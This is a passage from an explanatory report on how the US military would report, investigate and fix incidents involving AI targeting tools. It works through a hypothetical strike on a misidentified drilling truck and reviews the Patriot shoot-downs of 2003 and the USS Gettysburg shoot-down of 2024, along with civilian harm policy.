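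The fourth kind of incident is a near miss, so it would count if the recognizer flagged a pipe lorry and an analyst caught the mistake in time. Using the recognizer in snow would probably count as the second kind. It is less clear whether a death would count as the first kind, because the AI system itself must cause the harm. If an analyst confirmed the flag and an officer gave the order, a unit could argue that people caused the death, although the near-miss clause would probably still cover the event. If the recognizer is right but the strike kills civilians nearby, the program may not cover the event, so it would not replace post-impact reviews.

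The defense secretary would have to require "prompt" reporting to a designated official, but the text sets no deadline and doesn't specify who must file. The official would put reports into a standard form, look for recurring failures, and issue alerts and guidance. The program would also have to include a way to get timely access to logs, system data and model information, which could help reviewers obtain records from contractors. But the section doesn't require anyone to keep logs for a set time, so they could be deleted before reviewers request them.

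The official would then sort each report by whether it needs a department-wide, program-level, or local response. For the first two levels, the official would coordinate whatever response the secretary considers appropriate, which could include retesting or restrictions on use. Only department-wide cases require a written plan for corrective action, and someone must confirm that the plan's fixes are in place before use of the system continues.

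Confirming that a software patch is on all 200 drones would satisfy that last requirement, even if nobody had checked that the patch works. Retesting should probably be compulsory after a serious fault, but the section only makes it one of the responses the secretary may choose.

Troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report through a protected channel. If they did so in good faith, the Pentagon would be barred from retaliating against them, or taking action against their job or contract, "on the basis of that report alone". Because of the word "alone", an operator who admitted to accepting a flag after four seconds could not be punished for the report but might still be punished for accepting the flag. The clause restricts only the Pentagon, so an engineer fired by her own company for reporting would have to seek protection under other whistleblower laws.

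Congress's defense committees would get a report every year from 2027 through 2031 with the number of incidents, the main trends, the corrective actions, and any recommended changes to testing. Each report would have to be unclassified but could include a classified annex.

### Are the definitions too broad?

In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and points out that the bill doesn't define the harms. It also considers the protection for contractors weak. It warns that companies might become more reluctant to share unfinished models with the government if every weakness in them could end up in a report. Wiley advises government contractors, so it pays attention to their costs.

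The bill's supporters don't seem to have published a reply, but its text partly provides one. Under the three levels, most reports could lead only to a local response, which would make a broad duty to report less onerous. The program must also emphasize non-punitive reporting and protect companies' confidential information.

Wiley still has a point about testing. The third kind of incident includes poor performance in realistic conditions, and the program covers systems under test, so an ordinary failure in an operational trial might require an incident report. Trials are meant to find such failures, and the test team will already have recorded them. The Pentagon could avoid this duplication by accepting the test report, or a monthly list of minor faults, in place of separate filings. Narrowing the whole definition to actual harm would be a mistake because it would exclude near misses.

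A Senate bill from October 2026, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, has a narrower scope and firmer deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem is material. Every 90 days, they would also have to certify that the information they gave the Pentagon was still accurate. These deadlines are much easier to enforce than a requirement for "prompt" reporting. But the bill would not cover a small company that makes a faulty recognizer, and it puts no duty on the operator who notices the fault.

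### The repository and the aviation model

Under the Pentagon's Tradewind AI checklist, project teams are already supposed to add near misses to an "RAI Incident Repository" so that other projects can learn from them. The checklist sets no deadline, doesn't define a near miss, and has no procedure for responding to an entry. Section 1501 would make reporting mandatory and require an official to act on the reports.

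There are signs that voluntary collection hasn't worked well. Wiley writes that no federal program comprehensively monitors AI incidents. GAO reviewed how selected federal agencies, including the Pentagon, buy AI and found that they were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. The office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 was also short-staffed, with only three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. A compulsory program would bring in more reports and need many more people to read them.

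US civil aviation offers a long-standing model. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976, is meant to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names and publish what they learn.

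The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, can't use these reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the agency learns of the violation some other way. Pilots therefore have a personal reason to report their own mistakes. Section 1501 offers no equivalent protection. Its reports would go to an official the defense secretary picks, and it doesn't promise to remove names.

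An army could copy the neutral recipient and the relief from penalties, at least for honest mistakes that hurt nobody. Anonymity would be harder, because removing the names from a report won't hide who wrote it if only one crew was flying in the area that day. Secrecy would also limit how widely the lessons could be shared. Voluntary reports can't measure how often a fault occurs, in aviation or in war, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. If one tool gets a hundred reports and another gets five, the first may only have more conscientious users. An army still needs the automatic logs and random checks to estimate rates.

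### Did the program become law?

The House committee approved the defense bill, including the reporting program, by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, 2026, MeriTalk reported. The program is section 1502 in the committee's final version, reproduced on the website Bill Sponsor, because a provision on data recovery took its old number. The House passed its bill on July 22. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text on December 8, negotiated from that bill and its own.

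The House committee's vote doesn't guarantee the program a place in the compromise, and other proposals from the same subcommittee had mixed results. In May, the subcommittee proposed ten provisions on research and testing. Five keep their titles in the research part of the House copy of the compromise, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House of Representatives, 2026). Three more seem to return under altered titles, such as budget "guidance" instead of budget "certification". The other two are not in that part. The reporting program was in Title XV of the House version, so that is the first place to look for it in the compromise. Even if it is there, the negotiators may have changed its definitions or protections.

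The program was not yet law on December 9, when *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) described the bill as a draft. Both chambers still had to pass the compromise before the president could sign it.

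## How is an incident or a harmful strike reviewed?

Even if the reporting program becomes law, a report will only tell officials that something may have gone wrong. Somebody still has to find out what happened. After one harmful strike, the US military can open as many as five inquiries, each with its own purpose and rules:

| Inquiry | Purpose | Who runs it | Standard of proof | Who sees the result |
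|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-action review | Help the unit do better next time | The unit's own leaders | None; participants compare what they saw | Mostly the unit |
| Safety investigation | Prevent a repeat | Investigators working under the service's safety rules | No legal standard; they can name a probable cause | Commanders and safety staff |
| Command investigation | Establish facts and, often, fault | An officer whom the commander appoints | Usually the greater weight of the evidence | The commander; others may get an edited copy |
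| Civilian harm assessment | Learn whether and how US forces hurt civilians | A special cell at the command, or a unit that wasn't involved | More likely than not | The command, the Pentagon and Congress; the public gets a summary |
| Technical analysis | Explain the AI component's output | Government testers and the developer's engineers | No set standard; ideally a result that others can repeat | The program office and whichever inquiry asked for it |

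A command investigation and a civilian harm assessment use much the same standard of proof for different questions. The assessment must determine whether civilians were harmed, while the investigation may also have to determine whether a particular officer broke a rule. A court-martial, which can send that officer to prison, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An assessment can therefore conclude that a strike killed two civilians even if the investigator finds no misconduct and prosecutors have no case.

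A unit can hold an after-action review the same evening, but the participants know only what they saw, and the most senior of them may have given the order. Safety investigations mostly deal with accidents such as crashes. A strike that hit what the crew aimed at may not count as an accident, even if the target was a mistake, so a commander might have to specifically request an investigation. The technical analysis has the least settled rules of the five. It usually depends on a request from another inquiry, and an investigating officer who doesn't know that the software saves confidence scores is unlikely to ask for them.

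### The strike on the drilling truck

A water-drilling truck with its mast folded over the cab can look a lot like a rocket launcher from the air. In a hypothetical case, the recognizer flags one as a launcher with 91 percent confidence on a clear day. The operator accepts the flag after five seconds. An officer asks for a second source, gets a radar report of a large vehicle at the same spot, and orders artillery fire, which kills two drillers.

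The review team first preserves the evidence. It halts the automatic deletion of logs and video and blocks the next software update until someone has saved the version that was running during the incident. It also interviews the operator, the officer and the radar crew separately and soon, because people who talk over a bad event tend to settle on a shared account.

Next, the team establishes the effect of the strike. An aid group has reported that shelling killed three men at a well around noon. The unit's log lists no strike within two hours of noon, but the log uses Greenwich time and local time is three hours ahead, so the strike listed at 8:50 landed at 11:50. If the team had missed the time difference, it would have told the families that US forces weren't involved. The hospital counts two dead, so the team records a range of two to three deaths until it learns that the third man survived.

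The team can then rebuild the sequence of events:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:31:00 | The recognizer flags the truck |
| 11:31:20 | The flag reaches the top of the operator's queue |
| 11:31:25 | The operator accepts it |
| 11:36 | The radar crew reports a large parked vehicle |
| 11:41 | Another drone's crew writes in a chat channel that men are unloading hoses there |
| 11:44 | The officer orders fire |
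| 11:50 | The shells land |

Nobody in the officer's cell was reading that channel. The logs also show that the operator was getting four flags a minute, although the approval allowed only one.

### Replaying the flag

The team now runs the drone's video through the same model version with the same settings. Most trained models give the same output for the same input, so the model should raise the flag again with a score of 91 percent. If it doesn't, the team may have the wrong version or the wrong video. Drones often compress video before sending it to the ground, but an onboard recognizer processes the uncompressed video. The compressed copy might score only 62 percent, too low to raise a flag, and the team could wrongly conclude that the log was faulty.

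In this case the model flags the drilling rig again. As with the pipe lorry, the team tests the model on 100 similar vehicles, and it flags 55. The team finds that the training footage contains no drilling rigs. After the developers add some and retrain the model, it flags only 6 of 100 rigs that weren't used in training.

Testing the people is harder because anyone who knows that the victims were drillers will see a drilling rig at once. The team therefore recruits 80 operators from other units who haven't heard about the strike, and mixes the picture of the truck with ordinary flags, including real launchers. A quarter of them get the original conditions. The others get more time, a wider picture that shows a water tanker parked beside the truck, or both:

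| | Five seconds | Thirty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Original close-up | 17 of 20 accept | 15 of 20 accept |
| Wider picture | 6 of 20 accept | 2 of 20 accept |

Extra time made no clear difference with the close-up, because the clue wasn't in the picture. Most operators got it right with the wider picture, even in a hurry.

### Assigning causes

The team can now go through the possible causes and say how much each one mattered:

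| Possible cause | What the team found | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No drilling rigs in the training footage | Yes; adding them cut wrong flags from 55 to 6 in 100 |
| Model | High confidence about a kind of vehicle it had never seen | Probably; a low score might have made the operator hesitate |
| Interface | The close-up left out the tanker | Yes; acceptances fell from 17 to 6 in 20 with a wider picture |
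| Operator | Spent five seconds on the flag | Little; most others made the same mistake with thirty |
| Procedure | The rule accepted any second source, even a radar that can't tell a launcher from another truck | Yes; any large parked vehicle would have passed |
| Command | Four flags a minute instead of one, and nobody assigned to the chat channel | The pace mattered little here; the channel probably mattered a lot |

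An inquiry that looks only for violations can miss what caused a death. In this case, it would report that the commander exceeded the approved pace, though this hardly affected the outcome. It would miss the radar's role because the officer followed the rule about a second source exactly, even though the rule's weakness contributed to two men's deaths.

Responsibility for a mistaken strike can't be divided into shares, such as 40 percent for the model and 30 percent for the screen, because any one of several fixes could have stopped the same strike. Of every 100 drilling rigs, the model flags 55, operators accept 85 percent of those, and the radar confirms them all, so about 47 become approved targets. Better data would cut the 47 to about 5, a wider picture would cut it to about 17, and a second source that catches four in five wrong flags would cut it to about 9. Taken separately, these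 fixes would prevent 42, 30 and 38 of the 47 mistakes, which adds up to 110 because the same mistakes are counted more than once.

An investigator who had only the log could conclude that the cause was human error, because the operator took five seconds over a decision about people's lives. The army would then retrain her or move her to another job, but her replacement would probably make the same mistake, as 17 people in 20 do with that screen. Safety specialists guard against this with a "substitution test": if other people with the same training would probably have done the same thing, the individual is unlikely to be at fault. The design fault here was the close-up, which a finding of human error would have left in place.

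The AI mistook a drilling rig for a launcher, but the strike also resulted from what happened in the 19 minutes between the flag and the shelling. An officer treated a radar blip as confirmation, and a message that could have stopped the strike went unread. The same cell might well have shelled the drilling site on a mistaken tip from a human scout. If the review blamed only the AI, the developers would add rigs to the training data and everyone else would carry on as before.

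The developer would probably prefer a finding of operator error, and the commander would probably prefer a finding of software fault, so neither should control the technical analysis alone.

### Should safety inquiries stay apart from punishment?

Logs can't show everything the team needs to know. Suppose the operator had stopped examining any flag scored above 90 percent because her sergeant told the shift to keep the queue short. If she expects to be punished, she has a reason to say she looked carefully. If she did, the team would still discover the problem with the close-up, but it wouldn't learn about the sergeant's instruction, and other shifts would keep following it.

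The main argument for keeping safety inquiries apart from punishment is that witnesses will speak more frankly, and the US military has long accepted it for aircraft crashes. After a serious crash, a safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the service can't use what they say under that promise to discipline them. A separate legal investigation takes its own testimony and normally produces the public report. Both investigations can use the wreckage, the flight data and the maintenance records. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold confidential witness statements from a public records request, after the Air Force argued that witnesses would be less frank without the promise.

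The objection to confidentiality is that it weakens accountability, and this objection is stronger for strikes than for crashes. When a military aircraft crashes, the dead are usually the service's own people, and their colleagues badly want to know why. The victims of a mistaken strike are often foreigners who can't vote in the United States and have little hope of being heard in its courts. A confidential inquiry could be used to hide embarrassing facts. Commanders also have legal duties to report and deal with possible war crimes, which a promise to a witness can't override.

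Limiting what is confidential can answer most of this objection. The operator's statement could be protected while the video, the logs and the model version go to every inquiry. The protection should cover honest mistakes but not lying or deliberate disregard of a limit. Keeping the inquiries separate on those terms seems worthwhile, provided the other inquiry takes place and somebody outside the command can read its result. For civilians hurt in US operations, that other inquiry is largely the job of the civilian harm assessment.

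### The US civilian harm policy

The Pentagon drew up its current system after news reports about botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, released in August 2022, created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and analysis and put assessment cells at the military's major commands. It also called for red teams, internal groups that challenge plans and could question whether a supposed launcher is one. The department was supposed to finish the action plan's 133 actions by September 2025.

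The detailed rules are in the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (Instruction 3000.17, 2023), which covers operations with or without AI. An assessment cell must consider reports from aid groups, journalists, social media and local people as well as from its own forces. If a report lacks the date, the place or some sign of US involvement, the cell should try to get the missing details from whoever sent it.

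The cell, or another unit, then compares the report with records of US operations. The instruction requires a search window wide enough to cover every operation that might match, which would help with the confusion over Greenwich time. If nothing matches, the reviewers can recommend closing the case. Otherwise they normally go on to a full assessment, and nobody directly involved in the strike may take part in it.

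The standard of proof is fairly generous to people reporting harm. Reviewers don't need video or satellite images. The standard is met if there is reason to believe that US forces hurt civilians and no stronger reason to believe that they didn't, so evenly balanced evidence is enough. A command must reopen a case when new information could change the result. It must also publish the status and results of its cases at least every three months, although the commander can withhold details for reasons such as secrecy or suspected disinformation.

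The Department of Defense instruction provides only a little of the separation that crash investigations have. Its procedures include no promise of confidentiality for witnesses. However, when commands share lessons from an investigation, they must leave out anything about individuals' accountability.

The commander whose forces carried out the strike, or someone the commander picks, approves the result of the assessment. This makes the assessment less independent than the ban on involved reviewers suggests. The instruction also lists the minimum data that commands must keep, such as the weapon, the target and the units involved, but the list doesn't include whether software proposed the target. Without that information, analysts can't use these records to tell whether strikes on targets first flagged by AI hurt more civilians than other strikes.

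### Cuts from 2025

The system already had problems before the cuts. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that most of the plan's objectives were largely complete by February 2025, but that hiring was slow and only a few commands had practiced using their assessment cells. The Joint Staff's guidance also left out minimum standards for assessments, such as a list of questions that every cell should answer.

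That month the acting policy chief and the Army each proposed eliminating the Center or shrinking it drastically. In March, The Spokesman-Review reported that officials had told staff at the Center and at the Pentagon's civilian harm policy office that both would close. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a formal decision by April 2026, according to the inspector general, but parts of the department had already stopped work. The Army ended funding for a shared database of civilian harm, which was due to open in October 2025. User tests had found serious faults in the database, so it might have opened late even with funding.

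Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that the program fell from just under 200 people to about two dozen. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, it went from 16 people to one, although the command had said it needed at least nine. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Center went from 40 people to nine.

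Officials have given several reasons for the cuts. The Army called the program redundant. Officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered it "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". The Pentagon said publicly that it would integrate the work into the commands, according to We Got This Covered's *What do you know, it was Hegseth’s fears of wokeness*. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the Center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

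The redundancy argument has some merit, since Central Command already had its own rules for civilian casualty reports in 2018. But in 2021 the inspector general found that the command's records might contain errors and omissions, one of the weaknesses the plan was meant to fix. The integration argument is hard to reconcile with leaving one person at the command that was about to fight Iran. The commands didn't want the program closed. Defense One reports that Hegseth offered 11 of them three options, and nine chose the one that kept the most staff, a cut of 65 percent. The other two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

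Whether the cuts broke the law is disputed. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a civilian casualty policy and to operate the Center. Colby argued that the department complied because it had named a responsible official and the Center still had full-time staff. The DoD Office of Inspector General replied that the law also gives the official and the Center specific tasks, and concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, by a writer from the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, says the inspector general found that the Pentagon is violating the law, which is a stronger claim than the inspector general made. In July 2026, Crow and Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, and their colleagues asked Hegseth in a letter whether the department was fully following the policy.

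### Outside reports with almost no staff

In May 2026, a senator asked Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, whether the command had examined public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran. Cooper said it had not. According to The Intercept (2026), he also said the US had no means to corroborate them. Five days later, Cooper told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend on the reports. Just Security reports that only one of the reported strikes, on the school in Minab, matched a US strike.

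A weekend may be long enough to compare 40 reports with a strike log, and the policy allows a case to be closed after that comparison if nothing matches. But a weekend is very little time for the rest of the work, such as asking each source for missing details. At 20 hours a case, 40 cases would take one person 20 working weeks. If the command's search was as narrow as the one that nearly missed the drilling truck, it could have wrongly ruled out some cases.

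Turse reports that the Center has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. It could help match thousands of reports with thousands of strikes, but it would need testing like any other tool. Its most harmful mistake would be to reject a true report, and with so few staff, probably nobody would check the rejections. Officials also told Turse that the Center's remaining staff can't investigate major cases, including Minab.

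The Pentagon still acknowledges some harm. In August 2026, CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reported the department's official count of civilian deaths for 2025, which leaves out deaths from its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The program may partly return. In April 2026, Colby proposed rebuilding it with 70 full-time staff and moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff, which the commands supported. According to Defense One, this was still a proposal in late August.

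## How do a review's findings change a system?

The review of the strike on the drilling truck found a gap in the training footage, a misleading close-up, a weak rule on second sources and an unread chat channel. The next strike will be no safer until somebody acts on these findings. The main ways of doing so need different people and different evidence:

| Change | Who must act | Evidence that the fault is gone | Evidence that no new fault has appeared |
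|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the data or software | The developer, under the program manager | The new version rarely flags rigs it has never seen | It finds as many launchers as before in every approved condition |
| Add a regression test | Government testers | The old version fails the test and the new one passes | Later versions pass this test and all the older ones |
| Narrow the operating envelope | The official who approved the system; commanders enforce the limit | Logs show no use outside the limit | Units haven't turned to a worse method instead |
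| Change the screen or procedure | The program office for the screen, commanders for the procedure | Operators who haven't heard of the case reject rigs at a wartime pace | They still accept real launchers, and in time |
| Retrain the crews | Commanders and training schools | Crews catch planted rigs weeks after the course | They haven't begun to reject good flags |
| Suspend or withdraw the system | The commander at first, then the approving official | Every unit has switched it off | The replacement doesn't hurt more people |

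A commander can suspend the recognizer within minutes, but filming rigs and retraining the model may take months, so it makes sense to restrict the system first, repair it, and lift the restriction only after a retest. Suspension also has a drawback, because in the field trial the brigade learned of fewer than half as many launchers in time without the recognizer as with it.

Retraining crews is easy to order but often does little. Most operators in the review's experiment accepted the drilling rig even when they had extra time, and training cannot help them notice a tanker that the close-up does not show.

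### Turning an incident into a test

A regression test is one that a team repeats after every change to check whether an old fault has returned or something that used to work has broken. To build one from the strike, testers start with the drone's original video, the original settings and the right answer, "not a launcher". They run the test on the faulty version first. If that version passes, the test doesn't reproduce the fault, so a pass by the new version wouldn't show that the fault is fixed.

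A test with only one video is too easy to pass. If the developers add that video to the training data, the model may learn to ignore that patch of ground and still flag the next rig. So the testers add footage of other rigs, filmed from other angles and with the mast up as well as folded. They also add footage of launchers parked beside water tankers, in case the model has learned that a tanker is a sign of civilians. They withhold some of this footage from the developers.

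The retrained model wrongly flagged 6 of 100 unfamiliar rigs, down from 55. Its long-run rate could still be almost 12 percent, so the fault is much smaller but hasn't gone. Suppose testers then run both versions on 400 launchers. The old version finds 360 and the new one finds 340, because it is less likely to flag trucks with something long on top. In a month when 200 launchers and 40 rigs pass the drones, the new version would wrongly flag about 2 rigs instead of 22, but it would miss 10 more launchers. Testers can measure this trade-off, and the official who approved the system has to decide whether to accept it.

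Retesting a system is a better way to check a repair than waiting to see whether another strike goes wrong. If mistaken strikes happen at random, about once every ten months, and a repair has no effect, the chance of six months without a mistaken strike is still e^(−0.6), or 55 percent. The chance falls to 5 percent for a period of 30 months.

A repair that covers only the last failure can mislead even if it works. The model may have forty weak spots, such as drilling rigs, cranes and concrete pumps. If each is equally likely to cause the next mistaken strike, fixing one lowers the risk by 2.5 percent. The developers should look for the gap that allowed the fault, which here was a shortage of civilian vehicles with long equipment on top in the data. A wider picture and a better second source also help because they can prevent mistakes nobody has anticipated.

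### Owners, deadlines and retests

A finding addressed to "the force" can stay open for years, because everyone can assume that somebody else is dealing with it. Each finding needs a named owner with the authority and money to make the change. The brigade's operations officer could rewrite the rule on second sources within a week. The program manager might need 90 days to change the training data, and until then the brigade could require a second camera's view of every flagged truck. If the program manager misses the deadline, that restriction should stay in place, so that the program has a reason to finish on time. Somebody other than the owner should run the retest, since the owner will want to close the finding.

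An owner may have good reason to refuse a recommendation. After the cruiser USS Antietam ran aground in 2017, the commander of the Pacific Fleet's surface ships accepted the investigation's recommendations except number 14, which the commander considered already covered, according to the U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Grounding of USS Antietam* (2017). A written refusal like this lets other people check the decision, which they can't do if somebody quietly drops the recommendation.

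Interim limits matter because inquiries can be slow, and a faulty system left in use in the meantime can cause another death. When one British tank fired on another outside Basra in March 2003 and killed two soldiers, the inquiry took 28 months, according to the *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. It had to wait for a police investigation, was reopened when new evidence appeared, and then needed a special facility because of depleted uranium dust.

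### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which fire at aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot was automated but did not use modern machine learning. Its computer compared radar tracks with criteria people had programmed. Much like the recognizer's operators, the crews had little time to decide whether to believe a label on a screen.

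A British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait early on March 23 when a battery's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired under their self-defense rules, killing both men in the Tornado.

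The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) begins its findings with the automated classification. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

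The Tornado's identification equipment (IFF) failed without anyone noticing. It had passed a check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The air force had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the fault. The missile battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

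The Patriot crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and didn't adequately cover threats specific to Iraq or how to recognize false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

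Ten days later, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Tightening the criteria for anti-radiation missiles alone would therefore not have saved White.

The board's task force looked for weaknesses behind both cases. It described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With some 60 batteries deployed, they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

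If there were three million friendly passes, two shoot-downs amount to one per 1.5 million. To rule out a rate that high, testers would need about 4.5 million independent friendly passes without an error. No army can fly that many, so Patriot testers need to use simulators that include friendly aircraft in realistic numbers, and to search deliberately for flight paths that fit the criteria for a missile.

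### What changed after 2003

The British recommendations addressed the silent IFF failure. The commander who reviewed the inquiry called for a working IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would fit newer IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that the recommendations were being implemented, but this statement doesn't show that they worked. In a convincing retest, engineers would cut the power to the new equipment in every way they could devise and check whether the warning came on each time.

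The RAF could not change Patriot's criteria, because the system belonged to the US Army. The board recommended that American investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, applied the board's findings to an air defense system that Australia was about to introduce.

The US Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF mode, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, improving the connections between air defense systems, and giving operators more control over Patriot. Giving operators more control would require new software, displays and training. The IFF weakness was already well known from exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that it had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. It seems that nobody was responsible for acting on the finding.

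It is harder to establish what the US Army changed. SpaceNews, reporting on the board's summary, wrote that the Pentagon still had to do more to reduce the risk. DOT&E reported that a user test of a new version of the Patriot software began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013 with a second regression test. That doesn't show that anyone replayed the Tornado's descent, or that the new version would have classified the aircraft correctly.

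Written criteria are easier to repair than a learned model in one respect, because engineers can work out from a tightened rule which recorded tracks no longer match it, whereas they have to test a retrained model to find out what else has changed. The two share many other problems. Criteria written for the wrong threats can do the same damage as training footage from the wrong place, and a learned model also depends on sensors and data links that can fail without warning. Learned systems may soon do similar work. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was looking for AI to identify missile threats in September 2026.

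### USS Gettysburg in 2024

On December 22, 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces, who were attacking the ships. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. Another passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet. Gettysburg uses Aegis, an automated system that combines radar tracks and controls the ship's weapons. Investigators found faults in equipment, software and crew work, none of which involved modern machine learning.

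Several of them resemble the Patriot findings:

| | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The aircraft's IFF failed without warning its crew | The ship's IFF kept failing, and the sailors on watch didn't know |
| Shared air picture | The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived | The ship repeatedly lost Link 16, the data link that shows where friendly aircraft are |
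| Trust | The crew had trained to trust the system | The crew relied too much on the ship's technology |
| Preparation | Training neglected false alarms | The ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its strike group |

People on board knew that the IFF was unreliable. It had failed several times during the cruise, but this information was not passed properly up the chain of command, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators who took over in the control room while the jets were returning didn't know about the fault. The investigation described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, according to Air Force Times (2025).

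In 2005 the Defense Science Board warned that the problems of identification and shared data went beyond Patriot, and it named Aegis among the systems that needed better connections. By 2024 the Navy had a newer identification friend or foe (IFF) mode, but the same kind of weakness had appeared in newer equipment, and again the people relying on it didn't know it had failed.

The Patriot crew followed their rules, whereas investigators found that the Gettysburg captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the sailors on watch had enough information and time to prevent the shoot-down but failed to challenge the mistake effectively. After the first report of firing, the officer directing the strike group's watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. More human control,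 which the Defense Science Board wanted for Patriot, can't be the whole remedy, because a person who believes a wrong picture of the situation can make the same mistake as a computer.

### What the Navy has fixed

In its short account in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little joint training, weak cohesion, and a crew that didn't challenge errors forcefully enough. The account doesn't mention IFF or software, so someone who read only that might retrain the sailors and leave the equipment unchanged.

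Since the shoot-down, the Navy has spent over $55 million on Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives, TWZ reports. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships as well as the cruiser. The admiral who oversaw the investigation wanted dozens of Navy units and commands to receive the report. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that a new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to build the lessons of such mishaps into training.

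The software work was still under way in December 2025, a year after the shoot-down. The Navy could already update Aegis quickly. Nine months before the incident, it had fielded changes based on the fighting in the Red Sea (Eckstein, 2024, *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*). Even with fast updates, though, the Navy can fix only the faults that people report.

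Some causes can't be fixed by changing software alone. After the Truman collided with a merchant ship in February 2025, investigators compared the accident with two collisions in 2017 that killed 17 sailors. The Navy had promised to deal with the poor training and overwork behind those deaths. A senior official told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that the Navy had learned from the 2017 collisions, but also said that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled. An order to give crews more rest will achieve little if there is nobody to take the extra watches.

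Outsiders can't tell whether every Gettysburg finding has a deadline and someone responsible for it, because the Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 but has not said what other action it took against individuals. The airmen were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat, Air Force Times reports, and their accounts appeared on social media.

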